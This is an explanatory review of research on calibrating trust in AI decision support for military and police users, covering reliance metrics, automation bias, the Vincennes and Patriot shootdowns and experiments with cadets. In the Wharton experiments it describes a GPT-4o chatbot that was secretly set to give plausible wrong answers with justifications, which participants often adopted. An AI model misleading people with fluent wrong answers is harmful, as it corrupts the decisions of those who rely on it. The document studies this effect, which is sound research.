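# Explaining AI recommendations to military and police decision makers so that their trust is warranted

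## What makes trust in an AI recommendation warranted, and how is it measured?

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the formal decision. Soldiers and police officers use several kinds. A target-nomination system proposes people, vehicles or buildings to attack, and an object-labelling system marks what it detects in a camera or radar image. Crime-prediction software ranks places by forecast crime. Risk-scoring software rates individuals, for instance on how likely they are to reoffend. A face-search system compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the closest matches. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write assessments such as intelligence summaries or proposed courses of action.

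*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that the consequences of misplaced trust grow in that order. A commander who accepts a software-generated plan also accepts the sensor analysis behind it, whether or not anyone on the staff has checked that analysis.

An AI system is right in some cases and wrong in others, so decision makers have to judge when to act on its recommendations. Researchers measure how much people say they trust a system, how often they follow it, and whether following it improves their decisions. These measures often give conflicting results.

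### Trust, reliance and warrant

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on older automation such as autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help with the person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on, striking the nominated target or arresting the matched suspect. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention becomes reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it anyway because checking would take too long.

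In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a log of decisions, though a log alone doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

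Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capability, which leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capability, which leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

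Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capability. Because trust can match capability on average but not in particular cases, Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a system. For example, an analyst might reasonably trust an object-labelling system to label parked trucks but hardly trust it to label people carrying things. A single accuracy figure gives no basis for this distinction, and it can also hide higher error rates for some groups of people.

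Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) treat trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude of the person, and either can exist without the other. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness caused it. Their example is a model with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but if a user trusts the model because of its interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. This becomes a problem when the model gets worse, say after a change in the terrain or in the enemy's equipment, and the interface looks the same.

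This gives a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how good the system really is, by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with a source that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

How much trust changes when the model changes indicates how much of that trust was warranted. An army could measure this in an exercise by giving two staffs the same displays with different models behind them. A one-off survey can't measure it, even if the trust scores are high.

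Jacovi and Miller place two conditions on trust. First, a person must trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A face-search system might be trustworthy for producing leads but not for establishing identity, so asking whether officers trust it is incomplete without specifying the use. Second, the user must risk losing something if the answer is wrong. Without that risk, they argue, there is no trust to measure.

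They also describe two ways trust can become warranted. A person may understand how the system actually reaches its outputs and find the process sound. This requires some prior idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like, so a layperson may be unable to judge even a very simple model. Or the person may rely on evidence of performance, such as a record in use, results on a test set, or the opinion of an expert who examined the system. This evidence is reliable only to the extent that future cases resemble past ones, which is hard to ensure when an adversary is changing tactics.

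### The standard experiment

To find out whether advice helped, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done without it. In the usual experiment, the participant therefore judges a case alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 used this kind of procedure.

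Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built the most common pair of measures on it. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI gave the same answer at the start, because nobody can tell from such a case whom the person relied on. The rest are disagreements. If the task is a yes/no question, exactly one side is right in each, which leaves four outcomes:

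| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong | correct reliance on the AI | under-reliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | over-reliance | correct self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row in which the person follows the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the bottom row in which the person rejects it. Both range from 0 to 1, and someone who scored 1 on both would distinguish good advice from bad without error.

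### A worked example

Suppose an operator and an AI separately judge whether each of 100 images shows a military vehicle. The AI is right on 80 images and the operator on 70. Both are right on 55, only the AI on 25, only the operator on 15, and neither on 5.

The operator and the AI disagree in 40 cases. In the 25 where only the AI is right, the operator switches 20 times, so relative AI reliance is 20/25 = 0.80. In the 15 where only the operator is right, the operator switches 9 times and keeps the original answer 6 times, so relative self-reliance is 6/15 = 0.40. If the operator never abandons an answer the AI shares, the 55 cases where both are right stay correct, and the operator finishes with 55 + 20 + 6 = 81 correct answers.

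Always following the AI would have produced 80 correct decisions, so the operator's work on the images added just one. An operator who switched to the AI's answer whenever it was right, and only then, would have reached 95. Switching could not correct the last five cases, because the operator and the AI started with the same wrong answer.

Other common measures give quite different impressions of the same performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses three of them. The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is 89% here, because the operator initially agreed with the AI in 60 cases and switched to its answer in 29 more. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the operator switched, is 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. Accuracy among the initial disagreements is 26 out of 40, or 65%, compared with 62.5% if the operator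 had always followed the AI. Someone shown only the 89% might conclude that the operator and the AI were working well together.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. This operator meets that standard, by 81 to 80, despite having accepted 9 of the 15 wrong recommendations that contradicted a correct first answer.

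### Telling good advice from bad, and being willing to follow

Anyone can get a relative AI reliance of 1.00 by always switching to the AI's advice, or a relative self-reliance of 1.00 by never switching, so neither number means much alone. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes/no judgements under uncertainty, separates the two factors behind these scores. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Bias here means a general willingness to follow advice, regardless of its quality.

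Imagine that each disagreement leaves the operator with some impression of how believable the advice is. Right advice tends to leave a stronger impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap, and the operator switches whenever the impression passes a threshold. The hit rate is the share of right advice that gets past the threshold, 0.80 in the example, which is just relative AI reliance under another name. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that gets past it, 9/15 = 0.60, or one minus relative self-reliance. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves (d′) measures sensitivity and the position of the threshold (c) measures bias:

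d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

c = −½ × [z(0.80) + z(0.60)] = −0.55

Here z converts a proportion to the matching point on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero would mean that switching was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A negative c means a tendency to follow the advice. Comparing some hypothetical colleagues on the same 100 cases shows what each number measures.

| Operator | Switches to right advice (of 25) | Switches to wrong advice (of 15) | d′ | c | Final number correct |
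|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 10 | 3 | 0.59 | +0.55 | 77 |
| The example | 20 | 9 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 81 |
| Compliant | 23 | 12 | 0.56 | −1.12 | 81 |
| Discerning | 20 | 3 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 87 |

The wary operator and the one in the example are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and differ only in how much convincing they need to switch to the AI's answer. If a briefing makes the wary operator trust the system more, this threshold drops and the operator switches more often on good and bad advice alike. This adds four correct decisions, because the AI is right in most disagreements. Lowering the threshold further gains little. With a d′ of 0.59, no threshold yields more than about 81 correct decisions, and the compliant operator's extra trust adds none. The discerning operator gets 87 correct while switching 23 times, compared with 29 for the operator in the example.

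Raising the general level of trust can therefore only move the threshold. Raising sensitivity takes information that distinguishes the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, and this information does not always exist. Schemmer and colleagues point out that nobody can spot purely random errors, so the best policy in that case is to always follow the AI if it is better on average and never follow it if it is worse. Jacovi and Miller, by contrast, describe a model with systematic errors, which is right only half the time overall but does better on some kinds of cases than on others. An explanation that reveals this pattern does not make the model more accurate, but it lets the user anticipate when the model will be right.

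Participants in a real study seem to have been worse at telling right advice from wrong than the invented operators. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, 16 each, with advice that was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, participants switched from a wrong first answer to right advice in 29.6% of cases. They kept a correct first answer against wrong advice in 71.9% of cases, and so switched to wrong advice in 28.1%. By the arithmetic above, these nearly equal switching rates give a d′ of about 0.04, which suggests that participants could barely tell right advice from wrong. They mostly kept their first answer either way, and their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. Schemmer and colleagues, however, treat the 71.9% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice.

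A second group also saw which words had most influenced the classifier. They switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%, for a d′ of roughly 0.23. (Both values of d′ are rough because they come from group averages.) People's behaviour had changed, and they had perhaps become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

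The same distinction helps in interpreting results that seem positive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet explanations changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Such an overall score rises whenever people follow advice more often and the advice is usually right, just as the wary operator goes from 77 to 81. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a related pattern, in which explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-only explanations, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. This looks more like a lower threshold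 for following the AI than better judgement, though the inference is loose because the baselines differ.

### When one error costs more than the other

So far each wrong answer has counted the same. In a strike or an arrest it rarely does. Let p be the probability that the AI is right in a given disagreement, as far as the operator can judge. Following risks the cost of over-reliance with probability 1 − p, and rejecting risks the cost of under-reliance with probability p. The expected cost of following is the lower one when

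p > cost of over-reliance ÷ (cost of over-reliance + cost of under-reliance).

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a right one, the operator should accept a recommendation only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting a wrong one is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. In the example, the AI is right in 62.5% of the 40 disagreements, so an operator who cannot tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones should always follow it at the 50% threshold and never at the 80% threshold.

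The ranking in the table also changes at four to one, when each right recommendation rejected counts as one penalty point and each wrong one accepted counts as four. The operator in the example then gets 5 + 36 = 41 points and the wary operator 15 + 12 = 27, although the wary operator makes more mistakes. Never switching gets 25, which is better than both. The discerning operator, at 17, is the only one of the four who benefits from the system. Where over-reliance is very harmful and people can hardly tell good advice from bad, it may be sensible to ignore the advice.

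The harm from a wrong recommendation also depends on which label the AI gives. Wrongly accepting the label "military" can kill civilians, while wrongly accepting the label "civilian" can leave a threat in place. An operator can reasonably want stronger grounds for accepting a "military" label than a "civilian" one, and a single score pooled over both labels would obscure this difference.

### Criticism of the measures

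Researchers have not agreed on what to count. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, 10 used an older approach that considers only the advice and the final answer, and two used a third scheme based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The choice affects the measured rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. In the worked example, the older approach puts over-reliance at 70% (14 of the AI's 20 errors) because it includes the five cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. Relative self-reliance excludes those five cases and implies 60% (9 of 15). The gap is wider for under-reliance, which is about 6% under the older approach (5 of 80 correct recommendations) and 20% under the measures of Schemmer and colleagues (5 of 25).

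The five cases where the AI agreed with the operator's mistake may be the most dangerous in operations, because agreement removes the most obvious reason to look again. There is still a decent argument for leaving them out, since the AI didn't change the operator's mind.

Measures of switching, such as relative AI reliance, require the answer an officer gave before seeing the AI's recommendation. An officer who opens a list of face matches or nominated targets has usually not given one, so these measures usually can't be calculated from the system's logs. Asking officers to answer first would change the way they work.

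Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople, seven used a simulated AI, and most tested isolated decisions, with no chance for reliance to develop over weeks of use. Participants in the hotel-review study earned 12 cents for each correct answer, so they had little of the vulnerability that Lee and See and Jacovi and Miller consider part of trust. It is unknown how far the results apply to a targeting cell.

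A more basic objection is that all of these measures depend on knowing the correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust makes sense only when the correct answer is knowable, the standard for judging it does not change, and the options and goals are fixed in advance. They illustrate this with a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take in fog with a storm coming. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The advice was accurate and trust in it was well placed, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone experienced. Scoring the hiker on whether the advice was right leaves out the more important decision of whether to choose between the two paths at all.

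Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration just needs a better formal theory, with stated utilities and an ideal decision maker as the benchmark. They answer that such a theory works because it assumes the problem is already settled. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and their objection applies more strongly to some of the systems discussed here than to others. There is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same man, even if nobody learns it for months, and to whether an image shows a tank. A risk score is harder to check, because an officer who acts on it may prevent the event that would have shown it to be right. Whether to strike a nominated building depends on aims and alternatives that are missing from the recommendation. The measures in this section therefore fit object labelling and face search fairly well, but fit the decision to attack badly.

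Written assessments from language models often have no answer key. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes judging a single recommendation by how consistently the model gives it as the question changes. The procedure is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, then reword it without changing its substance, then add plausible details, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording has no warrant. If it changes only when details are added, it has conditional warrant. If it changes only in the broader or related situations, it has basic warrant, and if it never changes, it has strong warrant. "Warrant" here describes the recommendation, whereas for Jacovi and Miller it describes a person's trust.

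In tests on 100 paired choices, independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that had stronger warrant. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six, and the warrant categories added information beyond the models' stated confidence. The categories are useful mainly as a filter, because an analyst has good reason to discard an assessment that reverses when the options are reordered. But a model can be consistently wrong, and agreement among human judges is weak evidence of truth where people share the same blind spots.

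## Why do operators trust a machine too much or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine when one would accept equally good advice from a person. The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, even towards the same system.

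### Watching less when a machine is watching

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a basic flight simulator. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

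Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted them was on the same screen.

The students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

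The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. A questionnaire would therefore have suggested that they trusted it too little. When an aid announces nearly every event, watching the gauges feels like duplicate work, and people can stop watching them without thinking highly of the aid.

Experience does not reliably protect operators from trusting a machine too much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In an earlier study led by Mosier, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots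 using a traditional checklist.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may never have looked at the instruments, or may have looked and believed the checklist anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias and regard it as a kind of negligence. They call the second strong automation bias and regard it as deference, in which the person gives the machine more authority than the other evidence. Skitka's error counts can't distinguish the two, because the student presses the same button in both cases.

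Psychologists have explained automation bias in two ways that roughly match this distinction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick argued in 2000 that people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save mental effort, whatever they think of its authority. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review, traced automation bias to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues report evidence for both. When people could easily see information that contradicted a wrong recommendation, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether they followed the recommendation. When the information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered more than that belief.

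Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. On that basis, a system that recommends attacking a building should produce more over-reliance than one that labels the vehicles parked outside it, even if both are equally accurate.

### When checking does not pay

Over-reliance can also come from a fairly sensible calculation. Suppose that checking a recommendation always exposes an error if there is one. Checking is then worth the effort when

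chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of checking.

A hypothetical analyst needs 5 minutes to check a recommendation and loses 100 minutes to rework if they miss a wrong one. The system is wrong 10% of the time, so each check saves an average of 10 minutes of rework. The analyst therefore checks everything and catches all 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations.

An update then cuts the error rate to 2%. A check now saves only 2 minutes of rework on average, so the analyst stops checking and acts on all 20 wrong recommendations. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong recommendations followed, has risen from zero to 100% because the system improved. The analyst has still made a good decision, since fixing the 20 errors takes 2,000 minutes and checking all 1,000 recommendations would take 5,000.

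The answer changes if somebody else bears most of the cost. Suppose each error also leads to a wrongful arrest, and that the harm to the arrested person is equivalent to another 9,900 minutes. (No real exchange rate exists between an arrest and an analyst's time, so the number only illustrates the structure of the problem.)

| Error rate | Cost of one check | Average loss a check prevents for the analyst | Average loss a check prevents for everyone | Does the analyst check? | Should the analyst check? |
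|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | yes | yes |
| 2% | 5 | 2 | 200 | no | yes |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | no | no |

An analyst who counts only their own losses stops checking once the error rate falls below 5%, but if everyone's losses are counted, checking is worthwhile until the rate falls below 0.05%. Between those two rates, skipping the check saves the analyst time but harms the people arrested. The update that cut the error rate from 10% to 2% moved the system into that range.

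Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a real case in which people trusted faulty software and others were harmed, although the software was not AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system's users accepted that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault.

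The same calculation can lead officers to rely on the machine too little. If superiors punish an officer for acting on a wrong recommendation but forgive the officer's own misjudgements, rejecting the machine's advice becomes safer for the officer, even when the advice is good.

People probably don't do this arithmetic explicitly, and it doesn't explain everything. The students in Skitka's study believed that the aid gave a wrong instruction nearly one time in five, and they could check it with a glance, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. (They were working for course credit, so a mistake had little consequence for them.) The arithmetic also doesn't explain why someone who has already seen the contradicting evidence follows the machine anyway.

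Checking a machine's advice can take considerable effort even when people have nothing else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, such as looking for cancer in scans and interpreting heart recordings. Researchers had previously treated it mainly as a problem of divided attention. To check the software's advice on a scan properly, a doctor has to examine the scan again, which is much of the work the software might have saved.

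### When several people share the check

Adding a second reviewer gives each reviewer less reason to check. For the analyst facing a 10% error rate, a check takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 10. If the analyst expects a colleague to catch 60% of the errors, the check saves an average of only 4 minutes, which is less time than it takes. If the colleague reasons the same way, neither of them checks.

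Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person reduces errors. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring the display, but one also operated the controls and the other also solved multiplication problems. Pairs showed no statistically significant reduction in either kind of error. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the second student, though real staff officers have other work too.

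People may also feel that they share responsibility with the machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of omission and commission. This is only a correlation, and some students may have come to feel this way afterwards to excuse their mistakes.

### The Wharton experiments and the effect of a time limit

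The aids in these older experiments gave short alerts, whereas a language model can answer a question and give a plausible argument for its answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use such answers. In three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 participants, some at the Wharton School's laboratory and others online, attempted seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification either way.

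In a study by Shaw and Nave, participants consulted an AI assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles where they could. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call uncritical adoption of the AI's answers "cognitive surrender".

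| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The figure of roughly three quarters is accurate, but it overstates how much the chatbot changed people's answers. The wrong advice was always the answer that comes most readily to mind, so some participants would have given it anyway. In the first experiment, a comparison group without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, though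 participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the whole drop came from the puzzles where they opened it, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27% of the time people consulted it, which is still a large effect.

Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those with access rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% in the group without it.

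In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle had no reliable effect on how often participants followed the machine's wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). An analysis pooling all the experiments did find that time pressure made people more likely to adopt a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one, but the estimate was very imprecise (odds 3.19 times as high, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

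These results are easier to reconcile if the time limit mainly made people worse at solving the puzzles. When people worked on a puzzle without the chatbot, their accuracy was 46.9% with no time limit and 32.6% with one. Doubting a recommendation is also of limited use without time to find a better answer. In the pooled data, time pressure raised to 13.8% the share of cases in which people rejected the wrong advice but gave another wrong answer.

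Among participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice, its accuracy changed the share of puzzles they got right by just under 60 percentage points, with or without the 30-second limit. Those with unlimited time got 80.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 20.4% when it was set to be wrong. With the limit, the figures were 71.3% and 12.1%. A commander short of time might likewise gain a good deal from an accurate system but do worse with a bad one than with no system.

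How far any of this applies to soldiers or police officers is uncertain. The participants solved abstract puzzles with little at stake, and no training or local knowledge could help them spot a bad answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work as showing that AI is now as influential in decision making as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles are thin support for so general a claim. The finding that people often adopt a fluent wrong answer is much better supported, because it appeared in all three experiments. (Later sections turn to experiments on military samples.)

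### Losing trust after a visible error

In most of these conditions, nobody told participants during the task that the chatbot had been wrong. People who do see a machine fail may react differently. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that this happens even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms human judgement.

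Abandoning a system after one error can be a mistake. Suppose a system has been right in 47 of 50 cases and gets the next one wrong. Its record falls from 94% to 92%. An operator who is right 70% of the time unaided, and stops using the system because of one memorable error, makes about 22 fewer correct decisions in every 100.

Some loss of trust may still be reasonable. If the system mistook an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the operator should check its labels for other large, boxy vehicles more carefully. Extending that doubt to everything else the system does would be an overreaction.

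People who see a machine make errors don't always reject all its advice. In the third Wharton experiment, one group learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were more selective, whereas algorithm aversion would have led them to reject good advice as well. Shaw and Nave gave the rewards and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result also gives little reassurance about real operations, where an officer may learn months later, or never, that a recommendation was wrong.

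### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles and can fire on them without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the two services used similar technology in very different ways. The Navy preferred its sailors' judgement to automation, while the Army taught its operators to rely on the system. Under both approaches, the systems have killed people the crews did not intend to attack.

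In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft that was descending, and the ship fired.

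The crew failed to use correct data, but whether they distrusted the machine is debatable. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which suggests that they misread it under stress. It is also unclear what the system showed them. Kahn and colleagues give "friend", "unknown" and "hostile" as examples of Aegis identity labels, so the crew may have had only data from which they could have inferred that the aircraft was civilian, and overlooking such data is a different mistake from rejecting an explicit identification.

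The evidence that Navy training encouraged scepticism has a weakness too. Kahn and colleagues quote a manual that warns sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, and tells them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

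During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and shot them down, killing three aircrew. Army guidance from the previous year had made automatic engagement the default mode, partly because ballistic missiles leave operators very little time to decide. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the decision to fire on a wrongly identified target.

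Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, encouraged by the Army's guidance, by training that relied on rote drills, and by Patriot's successes in the 1991 Gulf War. They cite a description of operators "trusting the system without question". Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 paper by Cummings, say instead that the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but complied with the threat classification anyway. If that is right, their reliance on the system needs some explanation besides blind trust.

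Responsibility for the shootdowns is also disputed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that it found a series of human and machine failures and judged the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. So the operators' psychology is only part of the explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the shootdowns as automation bias, but they also argue that the term should not cover errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By that standard, the term applies to the Patriot operators only if they had the time and the independent information to check what the system told them.

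## What do experiments with soldiers and officer cadets show?

It is unclear what the crews in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns saw, or what they would have done without the machine. An experiment can control what people see and test what they do without the machine. To detect over-reliance, it needs a task with a right answer, some wrong advice, and a record of what people did. Four recent experiments on military tasks meet these conditions. Two others, with serving personnel, instead measured how often people approved strikes and how much they said they trusted AI.

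### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft

The largest experiment used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

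Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of the participants' skill. Participants therefore followed the advice in slightly under half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant from 0 to 1 on their combined knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI. They predicted that people with the lowest scores would avoid AI, those in the middle would rely on it too much, and those with the highest scores would rely on it about as much as they should. In their adjusted model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25% in between, and fell to 16% at the highest score. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

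The result for the highest scorers is less certain than these figures suggest. The published coefficients give a 16% chance of switching only at a score of 1.00, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score they give about 19%, almost the same as at the lowest score. Few people scored near the top, since only 25 participants answered both questions in the AI quiz fully correctly. Yet Horowitz and Kahn interpret nearly the same switching rate as aversion among the lowest scorers and appropriate reliance among the highest.

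Switching rates can't show whether that interpretation is right, because they don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following random advice. Among participants with low practice scores, however, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people choose when to follow its advice, at least in that group.

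Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often than these civilians. They did so nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians changed their answers about as often under either description (11.7% and 11.4%).

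The ratios between switching rates here are safer to rely on than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues report overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians in the text of their paper, but 14% and 23% in its summary tables, and they do not explain the difference. The 23% figure for civilians matches the one for the full nine-country survey.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to stated testing as a sign of calibrated trust. But the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding only to a claim about quality. Relying on such claims is sensible if the people who describe the system are honest and well informed. It would still fail Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, which requires trust to change when the system itself gets better or worse.

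### One set of mistakes, several percentages

Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In these rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 20 times and civilians 143 times. The error rate depends on what those counts are divided by.

| Rounds in the denominator | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 = 3.9% | 143 of 1,592 = 9.0% |
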